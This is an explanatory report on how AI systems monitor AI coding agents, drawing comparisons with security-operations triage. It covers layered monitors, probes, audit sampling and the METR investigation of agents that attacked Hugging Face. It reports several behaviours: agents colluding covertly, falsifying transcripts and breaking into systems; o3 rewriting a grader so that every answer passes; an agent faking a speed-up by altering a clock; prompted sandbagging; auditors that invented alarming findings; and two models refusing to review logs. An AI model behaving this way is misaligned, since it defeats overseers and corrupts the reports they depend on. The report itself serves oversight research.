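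A visible failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. They caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that immediately followed a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a reviewer who sees mostly correct work may lose this alertness between errors.

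### Showing evidence instead of conclusions

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of presenting an AI's help. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini model. They built an AI rater that searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed on a verdict.

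The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it judged only 60.5% correctly, while a majority vote among the workers got 71.3% right. Giving those sentences to people and accepting the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then divided workers into ten groups. One group had no help, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how individual accuracy on the 280 sentences changed in the main groups.

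| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| All of these, with confidence | 84% | Worse |
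| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Full explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quoted evidence was the only thing that helped when the AI was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Overall, quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, because the researchers tested it on people and measured its effect when the AI was wrong.

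With evidence and a majority vote among people, accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that rise may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could join this one. In a later round, unaided workers' accuracy on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then gave workers no clear benefit on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. Professional analysts might therefore gain less from such help than crowd workers did.

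Most of the combined system's remaining errors were also in sentences that the AI had judged with high confidence and people never reviewed. The published figures imply about 167 errors at 91.3% accuracy, of which about 125 were in those sentences. Like closing alerts unread, this arrangement gives people no chance to catch the AI's confident mistakes.

Security analysts may already prefer evidence, since those at the American university used their AI assistant far more once it captured screenshots from the original sources. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) applies the idea of showing evidence to long tasks done by AI agents. Its benchmark measures whether an AI monitor can find important choices that an agent did not mention to its user, and point to the evidence for them. The benchmark tests only the monitors, so it is still unknown whether their findings help users make better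 judgments.

### Showing how confident the AI is

In principle, a reliable confidence score tells analysts when to check more carefully. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, add a rule for acting on it. An analyst should escalate an alert when the calibrated probability of an attack is at least

t* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

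If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an alert is worth investigating when it has more than a 1 in 11 chance (about 9%) of being a real threat, even if it is probably harmless.

In Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, displays that followed this rule greatly reduced the cost of errors. But the simulated analysts only applied fixed thresholds. Those with a misleading display escalated only when the score reached 70%, so they were bound to miss more attacks than those with a threshold of 9%. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with people, but their published results don't include any human participants.

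Jain and colleagues tested confidence scores on people. The scores were fairly well calibrated, but people who saw them with a verdict still over-relied on the AI. The scores were more useful for choosing which cases people should judge.

### Hiding the verdict until the person has judged

Agudo and colleagues tested this remedy in two randomised experiments. In the first, 150 people read testimony about three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. Half saw a supposed AI's assessment before giving their own judgement, and the other half saw it afterwards. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony.

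Of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it before judging. After the people who judged first had seen the assessment and could change their answers, only 43.2% gave the right verdict. In the other group, 34.2% were right at the equivalent step, where they chose whether to confirm or change the AI's assessment. This 9-point difference could easily be due to chance.

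A second experiment with 260 people and clearer testimony confirmed the effect on judgement. When the testimony pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's verdict put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, while those who had already seen the verdict put it at 28.

Hiding the AI's verdict therefore protects people's first judgement, but they can lose much of that protection if they revise their answer after seeing the verdict. A SOC could preserve the first judgement by recording it and sending any case where it differs from the AI's verdict to another analyst. The experiments did not test that arrangement, and it would take more staff time.

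The delay also makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the AI's assessment first judged both of the cases where the AI was right correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. A SOC has to weigh this loss against the benefit on cases where the AI is wrong. Hiding the verdict makes most sense on cases the AI has cleared, where a human is checking for threats it missed.

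### Planting known errors

Planting known errors in the work reviewers check can keep them alert and measure how many errors they miss. Similarly, regulators in many countries require airports to use software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and airports use the results to identify screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that some of these images look unrealistic, which could make the method less effective.

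There is experimental evidence that planted targets improve attention, but none yet from people checking an AI. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays. Students found it more often when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and told the students afterwards where those targets were. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

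In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit of planting targets depended on how often they matched the real ones. Planting last year's phishing emails may therefore make analysts better at spotting similar emails but not new kinds of attack. Other remedies have done worse. Forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate misses of rare targets, and studies in which two people searched the same display had mixed results.

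Planted errors can also show whether reviewers could still do the work without AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the more capable an automated system is, the harder it is for people to intervene reliably. Gan and Gan show how this could happen even in a well-run organisation. In their model, a better AI checker raises error detection from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. The organisation then has less reason to pay for human practice, and when the checker fails, people catch 21.5% of errors instead of 75.0%.

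Those numbers come from a simulation, but doctors may have experienced something similar. Gan and Gan cite an observational study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of these procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or effort could also explain the decline.

### When more human review lowers detection

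All these remedies try to make human review better, but more review can also do harm, because people dismiss real alerts. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, express this in a formula:

D = P × [r × h + (1 − r)]

In this calculation, the AI-assisted system flags 98.4% of attacks, and reviewers confirm 90% of the real attacks among the alerts they review. As the share of alerts reviewed rises from 12% to 100%, the share of attacks detected after review falls from 97.1% to 88.5%.

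The result depends on the last term, 1 − r, which counts every flagged attack that nobody reviews as a successful detection. This assumes that the system acts on those alerts automatically and never fails. Reviewers can only remove detections in this model, so any mistakes they make lower the total. If unreviewed alerts waited in a queue instead, reviewing 12% of alerts would detect about 11% of attacks, and more review would always help. Review raises detection whenever automatic action stops less than 90% of the flagged attacks. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on counting unreviewed attacks as detected. They also assume that people review a random selection of alerts, and they ran the model without testing any analysts.

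Even under its own assumptions, the model does not strongly support less review. Among 1,000 events with 20 attacks, a 12% review rate would detect 1.7 more attacks than full review, but it would also lead to action on about 117 more harmless events. Few organisations would accept that if the action were to disconnect a machine.

The point is still sound, though, and the model's 10% dismissal rate is close to the phishing trial's 12%. Whether more review helps therefore depends on which cases people read. Reviewers with the final say on flagged cases can only remove detections there, and they can add detections only by reading cases the AI has cleared.

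## The case for automating AI oversight in the same way

AI developers have far more to read than any SOC. A security team could clear its queue by hiring enough analysts, but no developer could hire enough people to read everything its AI agents do. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories from its internal coding agents. Reading 10 million trajectories at ten minutes each would take 1.7 million hours, a year's work for more than 800 people. Ten minutes is optimistic, since the record of one long task can run to hundreds of thousands of words.

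Hall and Thompson (2026) conclude in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that models will have to oversee other models. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI companies already oversee their internal agents mainly with AI monitors, which they often build from their own models. The argument for these monitors is that without automated review there would be almost no review.

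### What a monitor adds to a few human readers

A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument is. Suppose a developer has 10 million trajectories, 1,000 of which contain serious misconduct, and its staff have time to read about 1,000 trajectories. A mediocre monitor catches half of the misconduct and wrongly flags one harmless trajectory in a thousand. A second AI then reviews the flags, keeping 80% of the correct ones and discarding 95% of the false alarms.

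| Procedure | Records people read | Cases of misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Monitor flags 10,500 records, people read some of them | 1,000 | 48 |
| Second AI reviews the flags, people read all that remain | 900 | 400 |

Without AI, the staff would probably find nothing. With one poor monitor they find 48 cases, and with the second layer they find 400. The second layer discards 100 correct flags, but the staff still find more cases because they no longer spend most of their time on false alarms.

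In practice, people would choose records selectively, for example by concentrating on agents with access to sensitive systems or searching for suspicious commands. But to match even the single monitor, their method would have to be 480 times better than chance, and a search that good would itself be a monitor.

The weak point is the 600 missed cases in the last row, which nobody reads, just as nobody reads the emails that Microsoft's phishing agent closes. But a developer that relied on people alone would have missed those cases too, along with nearly all the others. The fully staffed security team lost some protection by closing emails unread, but the team with six hours for 1,000 emails gained a great deal, and AI developers are in the second team's position.

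### What monitors look for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and any other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. For example, a coding agent makes a mistake if it misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong file. It takes an unauthorised action if it uses a password without permission, and it pursues an unapproved strategy if it edits a test so that its faulty code passes.

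A monitor therefore has a broader job than a SOC analyst, who mainly looks for intruders. It also needs to know what the user asked for, because the user may have wanted a file deleted. The benign triggers that fill security queues pose the same kind of difficulty. Mistakes are presumably much more common than deliberate misconduct, so a single recall figure for all three kinds of problem could be high even if the monitor missed most of the rarest and most serious cases.

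Detection is useful only if it leads to a response. UK AISI expects a monitor to trigger either an automatic safeguard or a human review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes monitors that block an agent's action before it does harm, and adds that oversight also includes investigating incidents afterward. Blocking requires a verdict within seconds, while an investigation can take days and draw on many records.

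Monitors usually read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to the reasoning outperform those that see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. It also finds that frontier models are generally, but not perfectly, monitorable. This advantage may not last, because Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening in the new models UK AISI tests, some faster than the institute expected.

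### Asking a person before each risky action

People can also oversee an agent by approving its actions in advance. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. By default, it needs the user's approval before doing anything outside those limits. This sounds safer than any AI monitor, since a person sees every risky action before it happens.

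*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) argues that constant permission requests make users less safe in practice. Many requests concern trivial actions, and frustrated users switch to "Full Access" mode, where the environment enforces no rules. The OpenAI team therefore built Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent approves or denies the actions that would otherwise need the user's permission.

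Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of these inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after 3. The user would therefore have been interrupted 3 times instead of 720, in line with the roughly 200-fold reduction they report overall. They note that the ratios vary with the task and the setup.

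Like Microsoft's factor of 6.5, the 200-fold figure measures how much human effort was saved, not how much danger was avoided. Trębacz and colleagues say only that Auto-review catches "many" of the actions people would want stopped, and no person looks at the 713 approved actions. Whether the lack of human review is a loss depends on what the user would have done otherwise. Someone who read all 720 requests carefully might have caught something that the reviewing agent approved. But even an imperfect reviewer is an improvement for a user who has just approved a hundred harmless requests and is unlikely to read the next one carefully, or for a user in Full Access mode, who doesn't see the requests at all.

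### OpenAI's monitoring system

In March 2026, OpenAI's main monitor for its internal coding agents was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of its most powerful models. It read each full trajectory, including the agent's reasoning, and covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mostly from unusual or local setups. OpenAI also ran other monitors, some of them older models, over the same trajectories, which offers some protection if a model fails to report misconduct by another copy of itself.

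People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system sent them about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories, and none at the highest severity. Even at an hour each, 1,000 alerts would take one person about six months to review, which is manageable for a large company. The monitors caught agents trying to upload files to the public internet and agents working around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI said it had found no sabotage or scheming, but how reassuring this is depends on the monitors' recall, which cannot be calculated from the number of alerts.

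By late October, OpenAI had a system with four automated layers and a human response at the end.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. As a model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that represent what it is processing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in those numbers. In its simplest form it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned from examples, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little cost. It also doesn't depend on what the agent writes about itself. On the other hand, a probe recognises only patterns similar to its training examples. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes researchers at Google DeepMind who wrote in late 2025 that most techniques for reading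 a model's internals struggle with long tasks done by agents. That limitation matters less for a cheap first check than it would for a final verdict.

Layer 1 is a model that reviews the record, much as a tier 1 analyst sorts an alert. Layer 2 is an agent that can look for further evidence before it reaches a conclusion, more like a tier 2 analyst. Layer 3 is a broader automated investigation. Some misconduct is clear only when an investigator compares several records, for example when agents cooperate and each one's part looks minor. People then decide how to respond.

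This order makes economic sense because cheap checks can cover far more traffic than expensive ones. But how the layers connect greatly affects recall. Suppose a probe and a reviewing model each catch 90% of misconduct, and their errors are independent. If the reviewer sees only what the probe flags, it never sees the 10% of misconduct that the probe misses, and together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If both see everything and either can raise an alarm, they catch 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 99%, but with more false alarms and at a much higher cost.

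Even so, monitoring takes considerable computing power. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The company has since extended a similar system to customers. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a recent frontier model, OpenAI says it monitors all external use of the model that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". It describes alignment, which means training the model to behave as intended, as the main defence and monitoring as an extra layer of protection.

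### What the flags reveal about a model

OpenAI also uses its monitors to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The obvious explanation is that Astra behaves better. But the number of flags depends on the monitor as well as the model:

flags = N × [b × recall + (1 − b) × false-alarm rate]

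Here N is the number of trajectories and b is the share that contain misconduct. If false alarms are negligible, the number of flags could halve because b has halved or because recall has fallen by half, for example from 80% to 40%. OpenAI says that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, so part of the drop in flags may come from misconduct that the monitor missed. The simulation is still useful evidence, since recall would have to fall by half to explain the whole drop. Measuring recall separately on each model would show how much of the drop each explanation accounts for.

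Monitoring also reveals problems that fixed tests miss because the tests' designers did not know to look for them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI noticed this during limited internal use and paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly places monitoring alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

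### Checking the monitors

Monitors also need to be tested. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and check specific claims about them. The evaluators would ask whether monitors cover every place the company uses its agents, whether the monitors would detect a rogue agent, and whether there is good reason to trust them. Apollo Research, monika_j and Hobbhahn's organisation, has announced a pilot with OpenAI.

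Coverage deserves more attention than it usually gets. The 99.9% coverage that OpenAI reported in March applied only to coding traffic. In July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's incident report, which Henry quotes, its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Henry concludes that monitoring did not fail, because nobody had switched it on. OpenAI now monitors every test and every reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) run for models at least as capable as Astra.

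The company's claim about the lost day is plausible. METR's later investigation found that the agents first posted on an unapproved message board on the evening of 8 July and that the attack started on 11 July, so there was plenty of suspicious activity to notice. But OpenAI made the claim about a system it was running after the incident, when it knew what to look for. One success of this kind is weak evidence about the next incident, which may look different.

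OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has testers try to defeat the system. It can measure recall on the recorded and simulated cases because it knows which ones contain misconduct, but these cases can't show how much the monitors miss in ordinary traffic. In March, OpenAI pointed out that its monitor had flagged everything employees had reported independently, along with other cases. This check is sensible because the employees' reports didn't depend on the monitor. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had caught them all, its recall on such cases would very probably be above 86%. But employees report what they notice, which tends to be the most obvious misconduct.

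An audit of unflagged records can correct for this. A developer could take a random 5% of the trajectories that its monitors cleared and examine them more thoroughly. It could then multiply the number of cases of misconduct it finds by 20 to estimate how many the monitors missed. In the earlier example, 600 of about 10 million unflagged trajectories contained misconduct, so a 5% sample would contain about 30 of them.

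That sample is also half a million records, far too many for people to read. A second AI would have to audit them, preferably one more capable or more thorough than the monitor. If this auditor caught 80% of the 30 cases and wrongly flagged one harmless record in a thousand, people would have to read about 524 flagged records to find 24 cases. The developer would then estimate 480 missed cases, or the correct 600 if it knew the auditor's recall. If the auditor tended to miss the same cases as the monitor, the estimate would be too low, and the developer could not tell this from the audit alone.

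People could read a smaller sample themselves, but they would learn little from it. They would expect to find 0.06 cases in 1,000 unflagged records, and finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30,000 missed cases. In the phishing example, several hundred emails were enough to judge the agent because attacks made up 2.7% of what it had cleared. Serious misconduct by AI agents appears to be hundreds of times rarer, so a developer can't audit its monitors with human readers alone.

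Random samples are good at detecting widespread problems and poor at detecting isolated ones. The chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of m missed cases is

1 − 0.95^m

If there is only one case, a random 5% audit has a 5% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one case reaches 95% only when there are 59. About 1,200 agents used the unapproved message board in July, so a random 5% audit would have included around 60 of them. It would probably have exposed the incident, but it would very likely miss one agent that did something equally harmful alone.

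### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The investigation that followed is the best-documented case of people relying on AI to find out what other AI agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI can exploit known software flaws. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files while looking for ways to cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

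Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which Hall and Thompson say often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person would need about 50 hours to read one and more than 30 working years to read them all. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished three or four transcripts.

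METR therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. Even if all of it went on the transcripts, that is only about $300 each. OpenAI raised METR's usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. At that rate, models could read 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each in under four minutes. METR could not have produced its account of the incident without AI agents, so the investigation is a strong example of the argument from volume.

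METR calls its analysis agents "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made errors it did not catch and that their biases probably influenced its own impressions. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, without questioning it. Sol was also one of the models OpenAI ran in the test, so in some cases it may have been reviewing transcripts produced by the same model. METR adds that its methods would not have worked if the analysis agents had been deceptive.

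The records had faults too. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The first sets of transcripts METR received were also incomplete. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI supplied a fuller collection for the third visit, but a small part of the relevant activity was still missing.

METR handled some of the unreliability by making its claims less precise. Its AI classifier often confused attempts to trick the test's scoring system with attempts to tamper with logs, so METR combined the two categories in its figures. It also used random samples. In one sample of 30 agents' trajectories, 9 agents had at some point received work that originated with one coordinating agent. The true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, which is enough to show that the coordinator had wide influence but not to measure it closely.

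Quotations offer a further safeguard. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of the agents' own reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish up to 30 of them verbatim. Finding a revealing passage among billions of tokens requires an AI, but a person can check in a minute whether the passage supports the claim. Similarly, in the Google DeepMind experiment, quoted evidence helped people without making them do worse when the AI was wrong. Quotations protect against false accusations much better than against omissions, because no person sees a passage unless an analysis agent selects it.

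Some mistakes lasted for weeks. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually the coordinator that had organised much of the work.

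## Whether the security results carry over to watching AI systems

A monitor that reads agents' transcripts does much the same job as an AI that sorts reported emails. But in Microsoft's phishing trial, attacks were fairly common, experts could classify each email, and everyone received the same 93 emails. AI misconduct is much rarer and harder to establish, and agents may change their behaviour when they expect someone to check it.

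### How well AI auditors detect misconduct

The closest equivalent to the phishing trial is a pilot study that Hall and Thompson published in October 2026. It tested AI models' verdicts on agents' transcripts, not the verdicts of a team of people working with those models.

Most of the material came from METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks. In 103 of them, agents gamed the task's scoring (reward hacking) without being told to. METR produced another 1,505 by instructing models to misbehave, mainly by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The models' written reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR had a second model remove those mentions. METR also looked for natural sandbagging, but the only possible cases it found were 32 runs in which an agent gave up early, possibly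 for innocent reasons.

Hall and Thompson gave transcripts to GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and added a second dataset of risky things that agents had done for real users. Two other Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs. With the auditors set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' summary of the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacking and that detection rates for sandbagging ranged from 71% to 81%.

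In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model found that its program shared a software library with the grader, and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking.

The 98% figure is probably somewhat high. METR tested GPT-5 on the same collection a year earlier, and at the same false-alarm rate its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. The two studies may have used different selections of transcripts, since METR published only about two-thirds of them. There are also few natural cases, so catching 101 of 103 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 93% to nearly 100%.

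The sandbagging figures are weaker evidence because the cases were synthetic. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and that real sandbagging might look just like the work of a less capable model. If so, a monitor would find no sign of it in the transcript.

Monitors also missed some misbehavior that was in plain view. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster instead altered the clock so that the program appeared to run a thousand times faster. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the false explanation that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A person who read only that explanation would have been reassured, much like the analysts in the phishing trial who saw a plausible explanation for a wrong verdict. METR expects better prompts and stronger models to prevent many such failures.

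### Rare misconduct and false alarms

METR chose the 5% setting because its researchers could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. A company with millions of transcripts needs a far lower rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has 10 million trajectories, 100 of which contain serious misconduct, and a monitor with 98% recall. People take five minutes to check each flag.

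| False-alarm rate | Serious cases flagged | False alarms | Correct flags | Hours to check every flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 41,700 |
| 1% | 98 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,020 | 8,300 |
| 0.1% | 98 | 10,000 | 1 in 103 | 840 |
| 0.01% | 98 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 | 90 |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, checking the flags from the 10 million trajectories would take four people about a year. The developer could afford that if the trajectories were a year's traffic, but would need about 200 people if they were a week's. By comparison, Anthropic's staff review about 50 flagged transcripts a week.

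Rarity makes the sorting more valuable, though. A person would find one serious case in every 100,000 trajectories read at random, but one in about 1,020 when reading the flags at the 1% rate. By the formula from the phishing trial, the monitor makes its human readers about 98 times as productive, compared with 6.5 times for the phishing agent. The trial's main lesson applies even more strongly here: most of the gain comes from what people no longer have to read.

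The trial's results on human accuracy carry over less well. Even though one email in five was an attack, analysts dismissed 12% of the attacks that the agent had correctly flagged. Judging by the experiments on searching for rare targets, a reviewer of AI transcripts would probably dismiss a larger share of correct flags after a thousand false alarms in a row.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the queue takes about 90 hours to review, which is manageable. But a test set the size of METR's is too small to show that a monitor's rate is that low. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n innocent transcripts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. METR's reviewers confirmed 1,014 innocent runs, so a monitor that flagged none of them could still have a rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 false alarms in the illustration. Developers can measure the rate on live traffic instead. Almost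 all of that traffic is innocent, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of transcripts flagged.

Live traffic provides very little evidence about a monitor's recall, the share of serious cases it catches. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a monitor that catches 98% of the serious cases would raise 1,098 alerts, and one that catches only 10% would raise 1,010. Ordinary variation in the traffic could easily hide that difference, so the low alert count that OpenAI reported in March is compatible with excellent or very poor recall.

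A stricter setting also usually makes the same monitor catch less. Suppose its recall falls to 50% at 0.01%. People would then find 50 serious cases in about 90 hours, and finding the other 48 that the looser setting would have flagged would take roughly 170 hours each. Hall and Thompson found this trade-off in their tests, and conclude that current auditors are impractical where catching nearly every case is vital, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

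The reasoning behind the second conclusion is that known errors can be subtracted. If f is the share of transcripts flagged, then

share with misconduct = (f − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

A developer can estimate how common misconduct is from the share of transcripts a monitor flags and the monitor's error rates. If a monitor with 98% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate flags 7.8% of transcripts, about 3% contain misconduct. This works well when misconduct is common. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which at a 5% false-alarm rate would mean that 3% or 4% of the transcripts contained misconduct. The method fails for serious misconduct that occurs in one transcript in 100,000. If the developer believed the false-alarm rate was 1% when it was really 1.01%, the error would add 1,000 flags per 10 million transcripts, ten times the number of serious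 cases.

### Establishing the truth afterwards

Security teams can often use outside evidence to establish what an alert meant. Investigators at the Illinois supercomputing centre had outside vendors confirm that a downloaded file was malicious, and a company that falls for a fraudulent email eventually notices that the money is gone. AI misconduct, however, may have no victim who complains. Identifying it can also depend on intent, for instance whether an agent that reported failure had really tried. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* notes that researchers often have to rely on rules of thumb to judge whether a run was bad, which leads to labelling errors.

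METR's collection shows how much such errors could matter. Besides the runs that people checked, it contains 8,229 that METR presumes to be innocent. METR expects about 6% of those labels, or around 490, to be wrong, which is nearly five times the number of natural reward hacks in the whole collection. A monitor that correctly flagged one of these mislabeled runs would appear to have raised a false alarm, so METR tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

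In other ways AI developers are better placed than a SOC. Their records are more complete than most security logs. A transcript normally contains every command an agent ran and often its reasoning, whereas the network alerts at Illinois could not have revealed 4 of the 11 known attacks. Developers can also replay past incidents through a new monitor to see whether it would have caught them, as OpenAI does. A SOC can do this only with the logs it kept.

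Developers can also plant misconduct whenever they like. Researchers usually give an agent an ordinary main task and a secret harmful side task, then check whether the monitor notices. Apollo Research, which builds and tests monitors, values this method because researchers know for certain whether the misconduct is there.

These advantages have limits. A complete record can still be inaccurate, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident show. Planted misconduct is informative only if it resembles real misconduct. In UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed anywhere from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. In the illustration, the monitor would miss between practically none and 23 of the 100 serious cases. Adding more test cases of the same kind would not narrow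 the range. The institute says that showing synthetic attacks are representative is a difficult, unsolved problem.

Anthropic set up three models as overt saboteurs and reports that a person working with an AI auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and three successes out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 37%. A model that sabotages covertly would also be harder to catch.

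Planted misconduct can be used to train auditors as well as to test them. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, planted hidden behaviours in models and rewarded an AI auditor for good investigations. Under their first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and added targets without planted behaviours, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low. In their best version, these innocent targets made up half the training, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, learned to audit about as well as the larger Opus 4.6. The Dropzone study apparently included no harmless alerts, since its report implies that both alerts were real attacks.

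### Errors that monitor and agent share

When a phishing email fools both an AI and an analyst, it is probably because the email is convincing. An AI monitor may also miss a problem because it is similar to the agent it is watching. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use one frontier agent to monitor another. Both may be versions of the same model, or have learned from similar data and rewards, so a course of action that looked reasonable to the agent may also look reasonable to the monitor.

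The news outlet Semafor reports that during METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, one of METR's analysis agents failed to clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. In a tiered SOC, the second analyst is supposed to correct the first one's errors, but here the second made the error worse.

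Testing each monitor separately can't show whether they miss the same cases. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 of 100 serious cases. If their errors are independent, about one case gets past both. If the second also misses half of what the first missed, five cases get past both. A developer would measure 90% recall for each monitor either way, and would learn the difference only by running both on the same cases.

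It is not yet clear whether models are lenient towards others from the same company. Hall and Thompson have begun work on this question but have not yet tested it. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, a benchmark of AI investigators built around a swarm of misbehaving agents, offers a hint. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the swarm came from an AI developer's internal systems. This remained true when the researchers altered the data to make the swarm look like Anthropic's, so loyalty to OpenAI is an unlikely explanation. The models may share a tendency to overlook the possibility of an internal source. Whatever its cause, this tendency would be a serious weakness for a company that uses its own models to search its own systems. Even the best models covered only about half of the known findings, though more capable models and those given more time did better.

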